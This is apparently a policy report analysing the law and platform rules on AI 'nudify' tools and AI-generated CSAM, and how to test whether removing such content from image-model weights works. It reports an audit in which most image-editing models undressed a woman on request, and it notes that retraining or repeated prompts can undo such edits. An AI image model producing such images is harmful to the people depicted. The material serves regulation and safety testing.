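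### The FTC's letters to "nudify" sites

On 20 May 2026, the day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) announced letters to 12 companies whose tools turn pictures of clothed people into sexualised ones. It did not name the companies publicly. The FTC alleged a breach only because the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of pictures. It did not allege that generating the pictures itself violated the Act, and it made no formal finding.

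Under the template letter from the FTC (2026), a public website can be a covered platform either by primarily providing a forum for user-generated content or by publishing, hosting or making available NCII in the regular course of business. The letter doesn't specify which applies to the recipients. A site with a public gallery fits the first description. If "make available" includes delivery to one person, the second fits a site that privately returns a picture to the customer who ordered it. A company running such a site could reply that nothing has appeared publicly for a victim to report.

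A nudify site could fix the alleged breach by adding a request form and acting on requests, while continuing to generate nude images of people. Removing nudity from its model wouldn't supply the missing form. But if the site is covered only because it regularly makes NCII available, an edit that really stopped this might eventually take it outside the definition.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices under an older law. If a developer advertises that removal has left its model unable to make nude pictures, and ordinary prompts still produce them, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. A developer is safer publishing the measured failure rate than promising that the content is gone.

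The FTC has also written to 15 major companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a flurry of federal prosecutions citing the Take It Down Act by July, some of which raised serious questions. In June the Justice Department also targeted publication by seizing websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

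### Synthetic images under federal CSAM law

The federal definition of child pornography, the statutory term for CSAM, covers photographs of abuse, computer-generated pictures that an ordinary viewer couldn't distinguish from pictures of a real child, and pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A separate obscenity statute covers drawings and cartoons, and it doesn't require prosecutors to prove that the child exists.

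Nudity alone counts as sexually explicit conduct under these laws only if it is a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. If the classmate is 16 and the picture doesn't meet that definition, the Take It Down Act may still apply once the user publishes it.

The First Amendment limits Congress's power to restrict images. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that pornography made with real children is not protected. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites *Ferber* to claim that AI-made pornographic images of children aren't protected either. That claim is too broad, because in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court refused to extend *Ferber* to virtual images that involve no real child and aren't obscene.

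Pictures altered from a real child's photograph are easier to prosecute because they harm that child. In 2014 the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota upheld a conviction over a picture that put a girl's face on an adult's body. When the child is wholly invented, prosecutors often rely on the obscenity statute. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin let charges of producing and distributing such images proceed against a man accused of making them with Stable Diffusion. The judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home, and the government appealed.

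### Liability for releasing a capable model

The federal offences mainly concern people who knowingly make, distribute, receive or possess an image. A developer who publishes a general model and never makes such an image doesn't fit that description. Federal law has no equivalent of the UK offence of making or supplying a CSAM generator.

A prosecutor could argue that the weights are themselves an image, because the statute's definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That definition plainly covers an ordinary picture file, but it fits a general model poorly, because the model needs a prompt and random noise to produce a picture, and the same weights can produce many different ones. The argument would be stronger if a model had memorised a particular abuse image and could reproduce it.

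Someone can also be guilty of aiding another person's crime, but this normally requires intent to help it succeed. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers while knowing that some would break the law. By analogy, knowing that some strangers will misuse a general image model shouldn't be enough. The analogy wouldn't protect a developer who advertised the model to offenders or trained it to meet their requests.

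As with the UK offence, removal is useful evidence of a developer's intent but will rarely decide a case. It also can't excuse other conduct. A developer who knowingly keeps abuse images in a training set can commit a possession offence, whatever the finished model can generate. A developer who generates CSAM to check whether the removal worked can also commit one, since US law has no testing defence.

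### Minnesota's ban on undressing tools

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* regulates the tool directly. A person who owns or controls a website, program or other service must not let users "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture. To nudify a picture of an identifiable person means to add a realistic intimate part that the original didn't show. The law also forbids nudifying a picture for a user and advertising a service that nudifies pictures.

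The word "download" means the law could apply to open-weight models. The law covers anyone who "owns or controls" the software, so it could cover a developer that no longer controls the copies on other people's computers. The developer may still own the model, and it has chosen to let people download it.

A person whose picture is nudified in violation of the law can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law has no exception for consent, no requirement that the company knew about the misuse and no defence for taking precautions. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, calls it "basically strict liability" in MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), because a provider can be liable even if it tried to stop the use.

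Removal can still reduce what a company owes. The maximum penalty is $500,000 for each successful attempt to undress someone. If users make 1,000 attempts, cutting the success rate from 50 percent to 1 percent lowers the maximum total from $250 million to $5 million. The total falls because 490 fewer pictures are made, and the developer's effort to prevent the other ten doesn't lower it further.

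A developer could also get credit under an exemption for tools that require the user's "technical skill". The law defines this as substantial, individualised technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the output. Typing a short instruction probably doesn't qualify. Retraining a model to restore nudity might, so the developer in the example release could argue that its edited file is exempt. That argument fails if repeated ordinary prompts get past the edit. It also wouldn't protect someone who modifies the model and publishes a ready-made version that anyone can use.

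Even removing nudity perfectly might not satisfy Minnesota's law, because its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh. In its brief, the state argues that the law covers a picture showing someone in a Speedo when the original photograph showed them fully clothed. The EU ban excludes many such images. To satisfy Minnesota's reading, a developer might have to remove swimwear as well.

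Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Minnesota's law leaves that protection intact. A host could invoke it for a model that a user uploaded, although a court would have to decide whether distributing software counts as publishing in this sense. The developer would find this defence much harder to use because it provided the model itself.

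### xAI's First Amendment challenge

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content, covers harmless and consensual pictures, and makes no exception for political, artistic or medical work. It also objected that a company could be liable despite enforcing its own rules against nudification. Minnesota answered that it was regulating what a tool does and that any speech belonged to xAI's users. It called takedown laws "downstream fixes" because the victim's dignity suffers as soon as someone makes the picture, and compared them to setting out buckets without repairing the leak.

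xAI's own figures became evidence for both sides. The company had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026. xAI could present these as proof of enforcement, while Minnesota presented them as proof that existing laws and company rules weren't enough. The numbers don't settle the matter, since they don't show how many abusive requests xAI blocked or how many pictures it missed.

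Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but considers Minnesota's law against them badly drafted and far too broad. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the US Justice Department filed a statement in which it took no side on the injunction but argued that the law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

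Minnesota's case is strongest against an app built to undress people in images, which has few lawful uses to protect, and weaker against a general model. The state says xAI can selectively disable the offending feature, and a hosted service probably can. The developer of an open-weight model would have to remove the ability before release, which would also prevent every user from making lawful images that depend on it.

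The court's rulings so far have rested mostly on timing. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order, a short emergency block, on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the lawsuit continued. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that he relied mainly on the delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then. The judge later also refused to block the law during the appeal.

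On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted the injunction he had refused. The law is on hold for now, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so the judges' views on strict liability for toolmakers remain unknown. Other developers should also be careful about relying on the injunction, because xAI had originally asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

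### California and Tennessee

California has focused on companies that keep deepfake pornography sites running. Its Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, allows lawsuits against those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the creation or sharing of deepfake pornography. A supplier that keeps serving one of these sites for more than 30 days after receiving the required evidence can be presumed liable.

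This suits payment firms and cloud companies, which can cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model has no continuing service to withdraw from a site that downloaded its weights last year. If the developer also sells that site technical support or hosted access, it can withdraw that service, and having removed nudity from the original model wouldn't justify continuing to provide it.

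Tennessee made it a crime in 2025 to possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. Like the UK offence, this one depends on the tool's purpose, so removing content from a model's weights would again mainly be evidence of that purpose.

### Negligence and defective products

Victims can also sue under general rules on negligence and defective products. These depend on how carefully a company behaved or how safely it designed its product, so removal could count for more here than under the federal statutes. A class action filed in January 2026 accuses xAI of failing to implement safeguards against deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Minnesota's brief lists later suits on behalf of five children and by two Arkansas families. It also says that SpaceX, xAI's parent company,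 has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims.

In one suit by minors, as in the example release, another company stood between the developer and the user. HODL FM reports that a third-party app had licensed xAI's technology and that the plaintiffs accuse xAI of omitting industry-standard protections. They also allege that the app still relied on xAI's infrastructure. An open-weight developer has no such continuing connection, so its responsibility for later misuse is harder to prove.

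Under a well-known test of negligence, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. When the precaution is editing a model to remove content, the probability used should be the amount by which the edit lowers the chance of harm. Suppose editing and testing a model costs $20,000 and one serious case causes a loss of $500,000. The edit is worth making if it lowers the chance of such a case by more than four percentage points. A popular model could lead to many cases, which would make the required reduction much smaller.

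The burden also includes lost quality and lost lawful uses, so it is easier to demand a precise edit than one that damages ordinary pictures of people. How much an edit reduces harm depends on how many abusers would download a restored version of the model. A developer that can show test results and a record of how long earlier edits lasted would have much better evidence of reasonable care than one that can only name the method it used.

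In a product-liability case, a plaintiff often has to show that a safer design was practical. The low cost of removal would help a victim show this when suing a developer who hadn't used it. Removal would also help the defense of a developer who had. Courts would first have to accept that the model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal court let a product-liability claim proceed against the maker of an AI chatbot app, but a free file of weights is less like an ordinary consumer product than an app is.

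The classmate would also have to connect the developer's original file to the picture. The developer would blame the third party's retraining and the user's deliberate act. Those are good arguments, but they weaken if the change was easy to foresee, and weaken further if innocent fine-tuning had already brought nudity back in the developer's own tests. Improving the edit after a complaint carries less legal risk than a developer might fear, because in federal court a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier version was negligent or defective.

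## What model-hosting platforms require

A model host can refuse a model before anyone downloads it, while a victim can sue the developer only after someone has made an abusive image. The largest hosts already ban models made to produce such images, and Hugging Face also tells uploaders to reduce the risk of some misuse beforehand. A developer could cite removing content from the model's weights as one way of reducing that risk.

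### The rules on Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub

Hugging Face hosts models for download. Its terms as of August 2026, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, require users to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material before uploading it. The rule doesn't specify a technique, so removing content from the model's weights and filtering its training data could both count.

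The upload duty doesn't cover non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults. ConductAtlas records that Hugging Face bans sexual content "created without explicit consent", as well as any sexual content involving minors. Removing only a model's ability to depict children would therefore help a developer meet the upload duty but do nothing about adult NCII, while removing its ability to depict nudity would help with both.

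In 2023, Hugging Face based its policy on consent, as it explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy*. According to ConductAtlas, it may also moderate content outside its listed categories, with consent as "a core value". The company can therefore act against a model of a real person even if the model breaks no specific rule. Removing content from a model's weights can support this policy only indirectly, since removal can't target consent.

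Civitai has a stricter rule on likenesses. In May 2025 it banned AI models designed to imitate real people, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The ban applies even if the model makes only clothed portraits, so an uploader can't satisfy it by removing nudity from the model. Civitai said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might let some of these models return.

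GitHub, a site where programmers share code, bans projects that are designed for making CSAM or NCII with AI, or that encourage or support it. It judges a project by how its owner configured and marketed it, what the documentation contains, which sites it links to and what help the maintainers give. GitHub says its separate child-safety policy also covers cartoons and AI-generated images. Removing content from a model's weights isn't among the listed factors, but it could help a developer show what a project is for.

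| Host | What it bans | What an uploader must do | How removal could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Sexual content made without consent; any sexual content involving minors | Take appropriate steps against child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material | As one of the appropriate steps |
| Civitai | Models of real people; some kinds of extreme sexual content | Leave out real people's likenesses | Hardly at all for a likeness model |
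| GitHub | Projects designed for or promoting CSAM or NCII | Keep the project's design, marketing and links within the ban | As evidence of the project's purpose |

### Reports and enforcement

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model starts a public discussion on the model's page, whereas a report about a comment goes to the company's moderators. Public reporting may work for a broken file, but it is a poor arrangement for the classmate in the example release, who would have to describe the abuse publicly and might draw more people to the model.

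Hugging Face can remove a file or close an account, but it sometimes begins with a request. In *Illegal or restricted content*, an employee told the operator of a Space that they were responsible for keeping it legal, asked them to add guardrails, and suggested not storing all the generated pictures. Storing fewer pictures would leave less illegal material on the site, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making it.

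Uploaders can tag adult material to put a warning in front of the page. Hugging Face explains that visitors can click through the warning or turn it off in their settings. The tag alerts people who want to avoid such material but doesn't stop anyone else from viewing it.

Platforms have enforced their rules poorly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. The models' purpose was clear from their file names, so a simple text search could have flagged them.

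In AI Forensics' audit *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed a woman on request. The group also monitored requests to Hugging Face Spaces, including some Spaces it had set up itself. It classed 73 percent of the requests as sexual, and 83 percent of those, or about 61 percent of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. A Space runs on Hugging Face's website, so the Space's operator could add a runtime filter that users can't switch off, but only 3 percent of the Spaces audited showed any sign of checking the finished pictures. The sample came from popular image-editing tools, so the percentages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole.

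### What moved hosts to act

Civitai banned likenesses of real people after pressure from its payment processors. Earlier in 2025, the processors had pushed Civitai to ban depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. At that point, Civitai only made likenesses of real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on them. When it later banned them entirely, Civitai said it had to comply to stay widely accessible and keep paying creators. It also cited new laws in the US and Europe.

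A payment company can threaten a site's income without proving that anyone broke the law, so its pressure is fast but imprecise. Some of the fetish content Civitai dropped was probably lawful. This pressure also gives developers little reason to edit weights, because payment companies judge a site by what it visibly offers.

The best-known withdrawal of a model, Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, had a different cause. In December 2023, researchers had reported CSAM in LAION-5B, the huge collection of image links behind Stable Diffusion's training data. By the time Runway, which had published the model there, took it down, many people had copies. In May 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, told GitHub that the same model, or substantially the same one, was still available on GitHub (eSafety, *Log 200 Document Set*, 2026).

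The regulator, eSafety, also got Hugging Face to add its upload duty. It had warned the company that Australians were downloading models from hosting sites and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children and abuse survivors. In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms for all account holders. The company must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

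### Australia's upload condition

Australia's rule is the closest existing precedent for making removal a condition of upload. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) applies to "model distribution platforms", which are services that make machine-learning models available as one of their purposes and let users upload them. Their terms must require appropriate steps to minimise the risk for each uploaded model, so a person who fine-tunes an edited model and uploads the result can't rely solely on the original developer's work.

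If the host learns that someone has used a model to make child sexual exploitation material, it must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model. It must also have systems that effectively deter and disrupt such use. If the regulator takes the host to court for failing to enforce its terms, the host must produce evidence of what it did. Test results for each version of the model would be useful evidence.

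Whether a step is appropriate depends on how far it reduces the risk and whether it is proportionate, given the service's scale and reach. The regulator, eSafety, advises in *Codes and Standards* (2025) that the most effective solutions combine safeguards in the training data, prompts and outputs. It lists these "among other measures", so removing content from the weights could still count. But a developer who had only edited the weights would have a weak case, particularly if no one had ever checked the training data for CSAM.

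GitHub disputed that the standard applied to it. In its letters to eSafety, it argued that its platform wasn't designed to distribute models, since it blocks ordinary files above 100 MiB and caps files in its separate large-file service at between 2 and 5 GiB. It also feared it couldn't enforce many of the required policies because it doesn't run the models and can't detect their misuse.

eSafety replied that distributing models need only be one purpose of a service, and that users could split a model into several files. It also counted supporting code and documentation as part of a model. eSafety has the better argument on size, because an adapter can be small enough to fit within GitHub's ordinary limit. GitHub's point about misuse is stronger, because a host that only stores files can't see what people do with them on their own computers. It has to judge a model by the file itself, the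 uploader's description and complaints.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of a host

The EU's Digital Services Act is more reactive. A host isn't liable for illegal content stored by a user if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. The UK offences have much the same exemption for storage services. Neither exemption applies when the host controls the uploader.

The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful because of an activity it relates to. A file offered as an undressing tool could qualify, since the AI Act bans supplying such a system, but it is unclear whether weights alone count as an AI system. Sample pictures are a simpler case, and in the US the federal takedown duty would apply to them rather than to the weights.

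Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A notice gives the host knowledge of illegal content if a careful host could recognise the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination. The classmate could meet that standard by pointing to a model whose page advertises undressing. A complaint that a general model has not had content removed from its weights probably wouldn't meet it, because the host would have to work out whether the model's other safeguards were adequate. If the host restricts a file, it must normally give the uploader reasons.

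EU law also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, so an authority would struggle to make a host test every upload for illegal models. A host can run such tests voluntarily, and doing so does not by itself remove its protection from liability. But if a test reveals an undressing tool, the host knows about it and has to act, so a cautious host might prefer not to test.

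The European Commission can give a special designation to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Designated companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take reasonable measures against them. A designated model host could adopt an upload condition as one of these measures. Smaller hosts do not have this duty, no matter how many image models they distribute.

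On 2 December 2026, the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission sent questions under the Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. According to Stanciuc, the companies have to describe how people come across nudification apps on their services and any steps they have taken to prevent this. A request for information isn't a finding that a company broke the law. The questions also went to companies late in the supply chain. An app store can remove a nudification app, but the model inside may have come from a host that received no questions, and another developer can build a new app on it.

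### Following a file through a host

Suppose a host requires removal for general image models. The developer in the example release uploads its edited model with a statement of what it removed and test results for that exact file. The host can check these documents in minutes. It can also calculate the file's fingerprint, a short code that identifies an exact copy, and compare it with the fingerprints of models it has already banned.

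Running the model takes more computing power but is still feasible. AI Forensics built a prototype in August 2026 that automatically found Spaces able to produce NCII. Suppose a host receives 1,000 image models a day and generates 20 test pictures with each, at five seconds a picture. That takes about 28 processor-hours, so two graphics processors could keep up. The test would almost certainly catch a model that produces nudity half the time, but it would have only an 18 percent chance of catching one that produces nudity once in a hundred tries. It can therefore find purpose-built undressing tools, but it can't confirm that a removal works well.

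A host can't test directly for CSAM, because generating it is a crime in most places. The host could test separately for nudity and for children, and treat a model that produces both as higher risk because it might combine them. Civitai acknowledges in its child-safety commitments that models can combine concepts in this way.

The third party then uploads the fine-tuned version. Its fingerprint no longer matches that of the developer's file, since changing any of the weights changes the fingerprint. The host can ask the uploader which model it came from and run the same test on both. The host could reasonably require that the altered version not produce much more nudity than the model it came from. This would catch the third party's model, and would also warn someone who had accidentally brought nudity back while fine-tuning the model for a children's story app.

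Adapters are harder to test because they do nothing on their own. A host can test an adapter with the base model its uploader names, but users can combine it with others. Fifty popular base models and 2,000 adapters make 100,000 pairs to test, not counting combinations that use several adapters at once.

| Stage | What a host can check cheaply | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uploads the edited model | Statement, test results and a few test pictures | Rare failures and hostile prompts |
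| Someone uploads a banned model again | Fingerprint | Any altered copy |
| Modifier uploads a fine-tuned version | Name, description, sample pictures and a comparison with the parent | A false account of where the model came from |
| Modifier uploads an adapter | The same, using the named base model | Other base models and combinations |
| User runs the file at home | Nothing | Everything that happens after download |

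A partner company already scans Hugging Face's models for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download a model, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. The site could show the results of a nudity test in the same place, though these would be less certain than a match with a known virus, because an image model produces a different picture each time.

A host that runs models on its own site can go further. In late 2023 Civitai began adding a small file to its image generator, meant to steer pictures away from childlike features. By 5 December it had applied the file to more than 1.4 million images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. This safeguard covered only images made on Civitai, so someone who downloaded the same model and ran it at home would not have had the file. Removing the content from the model's weights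 could fill that gap.

The condition shouldn't apply to every model. Many people use open models for lawful adult art, and a host that required nudity to be removed from every model would lose those users along with the abusers. The case for the condition is strongest for image-editing models, which start from a photograph the user supplies, and for general models that uploaders don't label as adult. Removing nudity from a base model could also limit what likeness adapters do, since an adapter trained only on clothed portraits supplies a face while the base model supplies much of the rest of the image. But further training can bring nudity back, and a user can switch to an unedited base model.

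### Do strict hosts push models to lax ones?

Critics of strict rules argue that banned models simply move to other platforms, and there is good evidence that many do. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of Civitai's likeness models turned up on Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. The reporter found them using data that the researchers Wagner and Cetinic had collected on Civitai's models. Not all of them were necessarily tools for abuse, because a likeness model produces sexual pictures only if someone prompts it to.

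The count shows that files moved, but it doesn't show how many users followed. Civitai had offered reviews, sample pictures and an image generator alongside its models. Finding a copy elsewhere and running it at home takes more work, and some people will give up. 404 Media expected the ban to make non-consensual pornography significantly harder to produce, at least for a time. Download figures for the same models before and after the move would show whether it did.

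The models moved to Hugging Face, which already prohibited sexual content made without consent, so the two sites differed mainly in how well they enforced their policies. This makes the problem easier to fix than the critics suggest, because regulators can press the second host too. eSafety did so within months, although the duty Hugging Face then adopted covers child sexual exploitation and leaves out non-consensual intimate images of adults.

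Pressure from one country can lead a platform to restrict access only there. The operator of three popular nudify services, which together drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, withdrew them from that country after a formal warning from eSafety. The announcement covered only access in Australia. Civitai similarly blocked UK visitors but kept the models available everywhere else.

Users will always share some models directly or through hosts that ignore complaints. An upload condition can still make those models harder to find on the most popular sites, which should deter casual abusers most.

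## How a removal claim could be tested

A host or regulator needs to know whether a removal worked before it gives a developer credit for removing content from a model. Testing this by asking the model for the content is risky when the content is CSAM, because if the removal has failed, the tester creates an illegal image. The IWF has warned that testers can commit this offence inadvertently, so even a check for ordinary nudity carries some risk if the model draws someone who looks under 18.

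Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify the effectiveness of any interventions". Removing content from a model's weights is one such intervention, so a developer can publish an edit meant to prevent CSAM without having lawfully tested it on CSAM.

### Who may test for illegal images

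The UK has gone furthest towards solving this. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test technology. Authorised testers could investigate whether a tool was built to make illegal material, or whether an ordinary tool can make it. A regulator would want the second test for an edited model. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The power covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as child abuse images.

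Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that the defence could help a company find weaknesses in its models and "design out harmful outputs", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). A developer working on removal would test the model, edit it and test it again. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says ministers could also let organisations possess CSAM generators for testing. A charity could then study the altered models that offenders use and tell developers which edits they had reversed.

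The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects no testers until ministers make regulations, Parliament approves them and a minister authorises the tester. As of early December, ministers appear not to have made any regulations. The government promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to protect researchers' wellbeing. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The fees could discourage small developers who give their models away.

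The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) explains why the UK government wants one authorisation scheme for the whole country. Separate schemes could apply different criteria and leave testers unsure of the law. The government also wants to be able to fine authorised testers who break their conditions, because a careless tester could leak the images the scheme is meant to prevent.

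The list of offences that the new defence can cover includes creating an intimate image of an adult without consent and making a CSAM generator, but not making or supplying an intimate image generator. A tester who retrains an edited model to see whether nudity returns may end up with a tool that can make NCII. A court would probably accept that the tester didn't make it for that use, and a separate defence covers acts done to prevent crime. Ministers could remove the doubt by adding the missing offence to the list.

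EU law gives testers only limited protection. Under Recital 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Act's ban on CSAM systems shouldn't prevent red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) to check whether a system complies, where a "without right" defence applies under national law. That phrase comes from a 2011 directive, which requires member states to punish CSAM offences committed "without right" and so allows for legitimate reasons. The recital doesn't itself create a defence to a national criminal charge, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another.

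US federal law has no defence for testing. The closest is a narrow defence for a person who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It might help a tester who produced an image by accident, but it doesn't cover producing images deliberately, and a test of several thousand prompts could exceed the limit within minutes.

### Should testing be compulsory?

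The UK power permits testing but doesn't require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants AI developers to have a duty to use the new provision and said that testing "cannot be optional", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). The argument for a duty is strong, because the companies that volunteer will tend to be those that already take care, and a developer that suspects its edit is weak has a reason to avoid testing it.

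Requiring every developer to generate illegal images would still be a poor rule. It would spread the material to hundreds of companies, many with no experience of storing it securely or supporting the staff who see it. It also wouldn't reach the anonymous modifier in the example release, who wouldn't apply for authorisation. A better rule would require every company that releases a general image model to run lawful substitute tests, and leave direct tests for CSAM to a few authorised bodies.

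### Lawful substitutes

Testers can check directly whether a model can make NCII of adults, because consent makes the test images lawful. A tester could recruit adults who explicitly consent and see whether an image-editing model undresses them in their own photographs. The tester would need to store the results securely and delete them on request. A small group can't represent everyone, so it should include women and men of different ages, builds and skin colours. For a larger sample, the tester could use pictures of invented adults.

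No one can consent to CSAM on a child's behalf, so a tester without authorisation needs a proxy, a lawful test whose result stands in for that of the illegal one. One proxy is to check separately for nudity and for children, as a host could do. If the model produces no nudity, the tester can infer that it probably won't produce nude children either. Another is to test a harmless combination, such as a child wearing glasses, which Creţu and colleagues used in their study.

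Stopping the test before the model finishes the picture still carries legal risk, because a partly denoised picture may already fit the US definition of a visual depiction.

A proxy result is evidence about the real risk only if three assumptions hold. First, the edit must affect the proxy and the illegal content in the same way, which it might not if the developer trained it mainly on pictures of adult women. Second, the detector must recognise both equally well. Third, people looking for CSAM must try no harder than the testers did, which is doubtful given the effort Creţu and colleagues expect from them.

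Let p be the failure rate on the proxy and q the failure rate on the illegal content. To draw a conclusion about q, the tester has to assume that:

q ≤ c × p

The real failure rate could be up to c times the proxy failure rate. If c is 1, the proxy is at least as demanding as the real test. If c is 5 and the proxy failure rate is 0.1 percent, the real rate could be as high as 0.5 percent. Nobody has published a value of c for nudity removal and CSAM, so a developer who assumes it is 1 leaves the most important part of the removal claim untested.

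Authorised testers could measure how well the lawful proxy predicts the result of the otherwise illegal test. A body such as the IWF could run both on the same ten or twenty models and publish how closely the results agree, without publishing any images or prompts. Other developers could then use the proxy with some idea of its error. This may be the most valuable use of the UK defence, since it would improve tests by people who never receive authorisation. Until then, developers have good reason to hold back a model that fails the proxy test, but a pass is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

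### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester generates n pictures and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably consistent with it is the one that would give a clean result only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately:

r ≤ 3/n

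If a model produces none of the removed content in n tests, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the rate at which it would. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1 percent. At that rate, 10 million comparable attempts would produce 10,000 images. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000.

The detector also misses some failures. If it misses a share m of them, the tester sees failures at a rate of only r(1 − m), so the bound becomes:

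r ≤ 3/(n(1 − m))

One nudity detector missed 21 to 25 percent of obvious nudity in published tests. The table uses a miss rate of 25 percent and an assumed time of five seconds per picture on one graphics processor.

| Clean tests | Upper bound, perfect detector | Upper bound, detector misses a quarter | Images that 10 million attempts could still yield, with that detector | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
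| 300 | 1% | 1.3% | 133,000 | 25 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% | 13,300 | 4 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.013% | 1,330 | 42 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 13 | 174 days |

A developer can easily run 30,000 tests, so a file that includes only a few hundred needs an explanation. A large company with a hundred processors could run three million, but people couldn't check that many pictures by hand, so the result would depend heavily on the detector.

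Most edited models fail sometimes. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, two raise it to 6.3, and ten raise it to 17. A model that fails twice in 3,000 tests therefore has an upper bound of about 0.2 percent, which would still be far below the 12.2 percent that remained on FLUX.1 dev after the TEA edit.

Even after 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be high enough to give someone who makes 3,000 attempts a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that an abuser's chance is no more than 5 percent, the tester needs about 58 times as many clean tests as the abuser makes attempts. That means roughly 5,800 clean tests for 100 attempts, and 175,000 for 3,000 attempts.

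Testers can also count the same evidence twice by treating ten pictures from one prompt as ten independent tests. A prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. If a tester makes 3,000 pictures from 300 prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never does, the test amounts to only 300 independent tries, and the bound is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Testers therefore learn more from a wide range of prompts than from many pictures of a few prompts.

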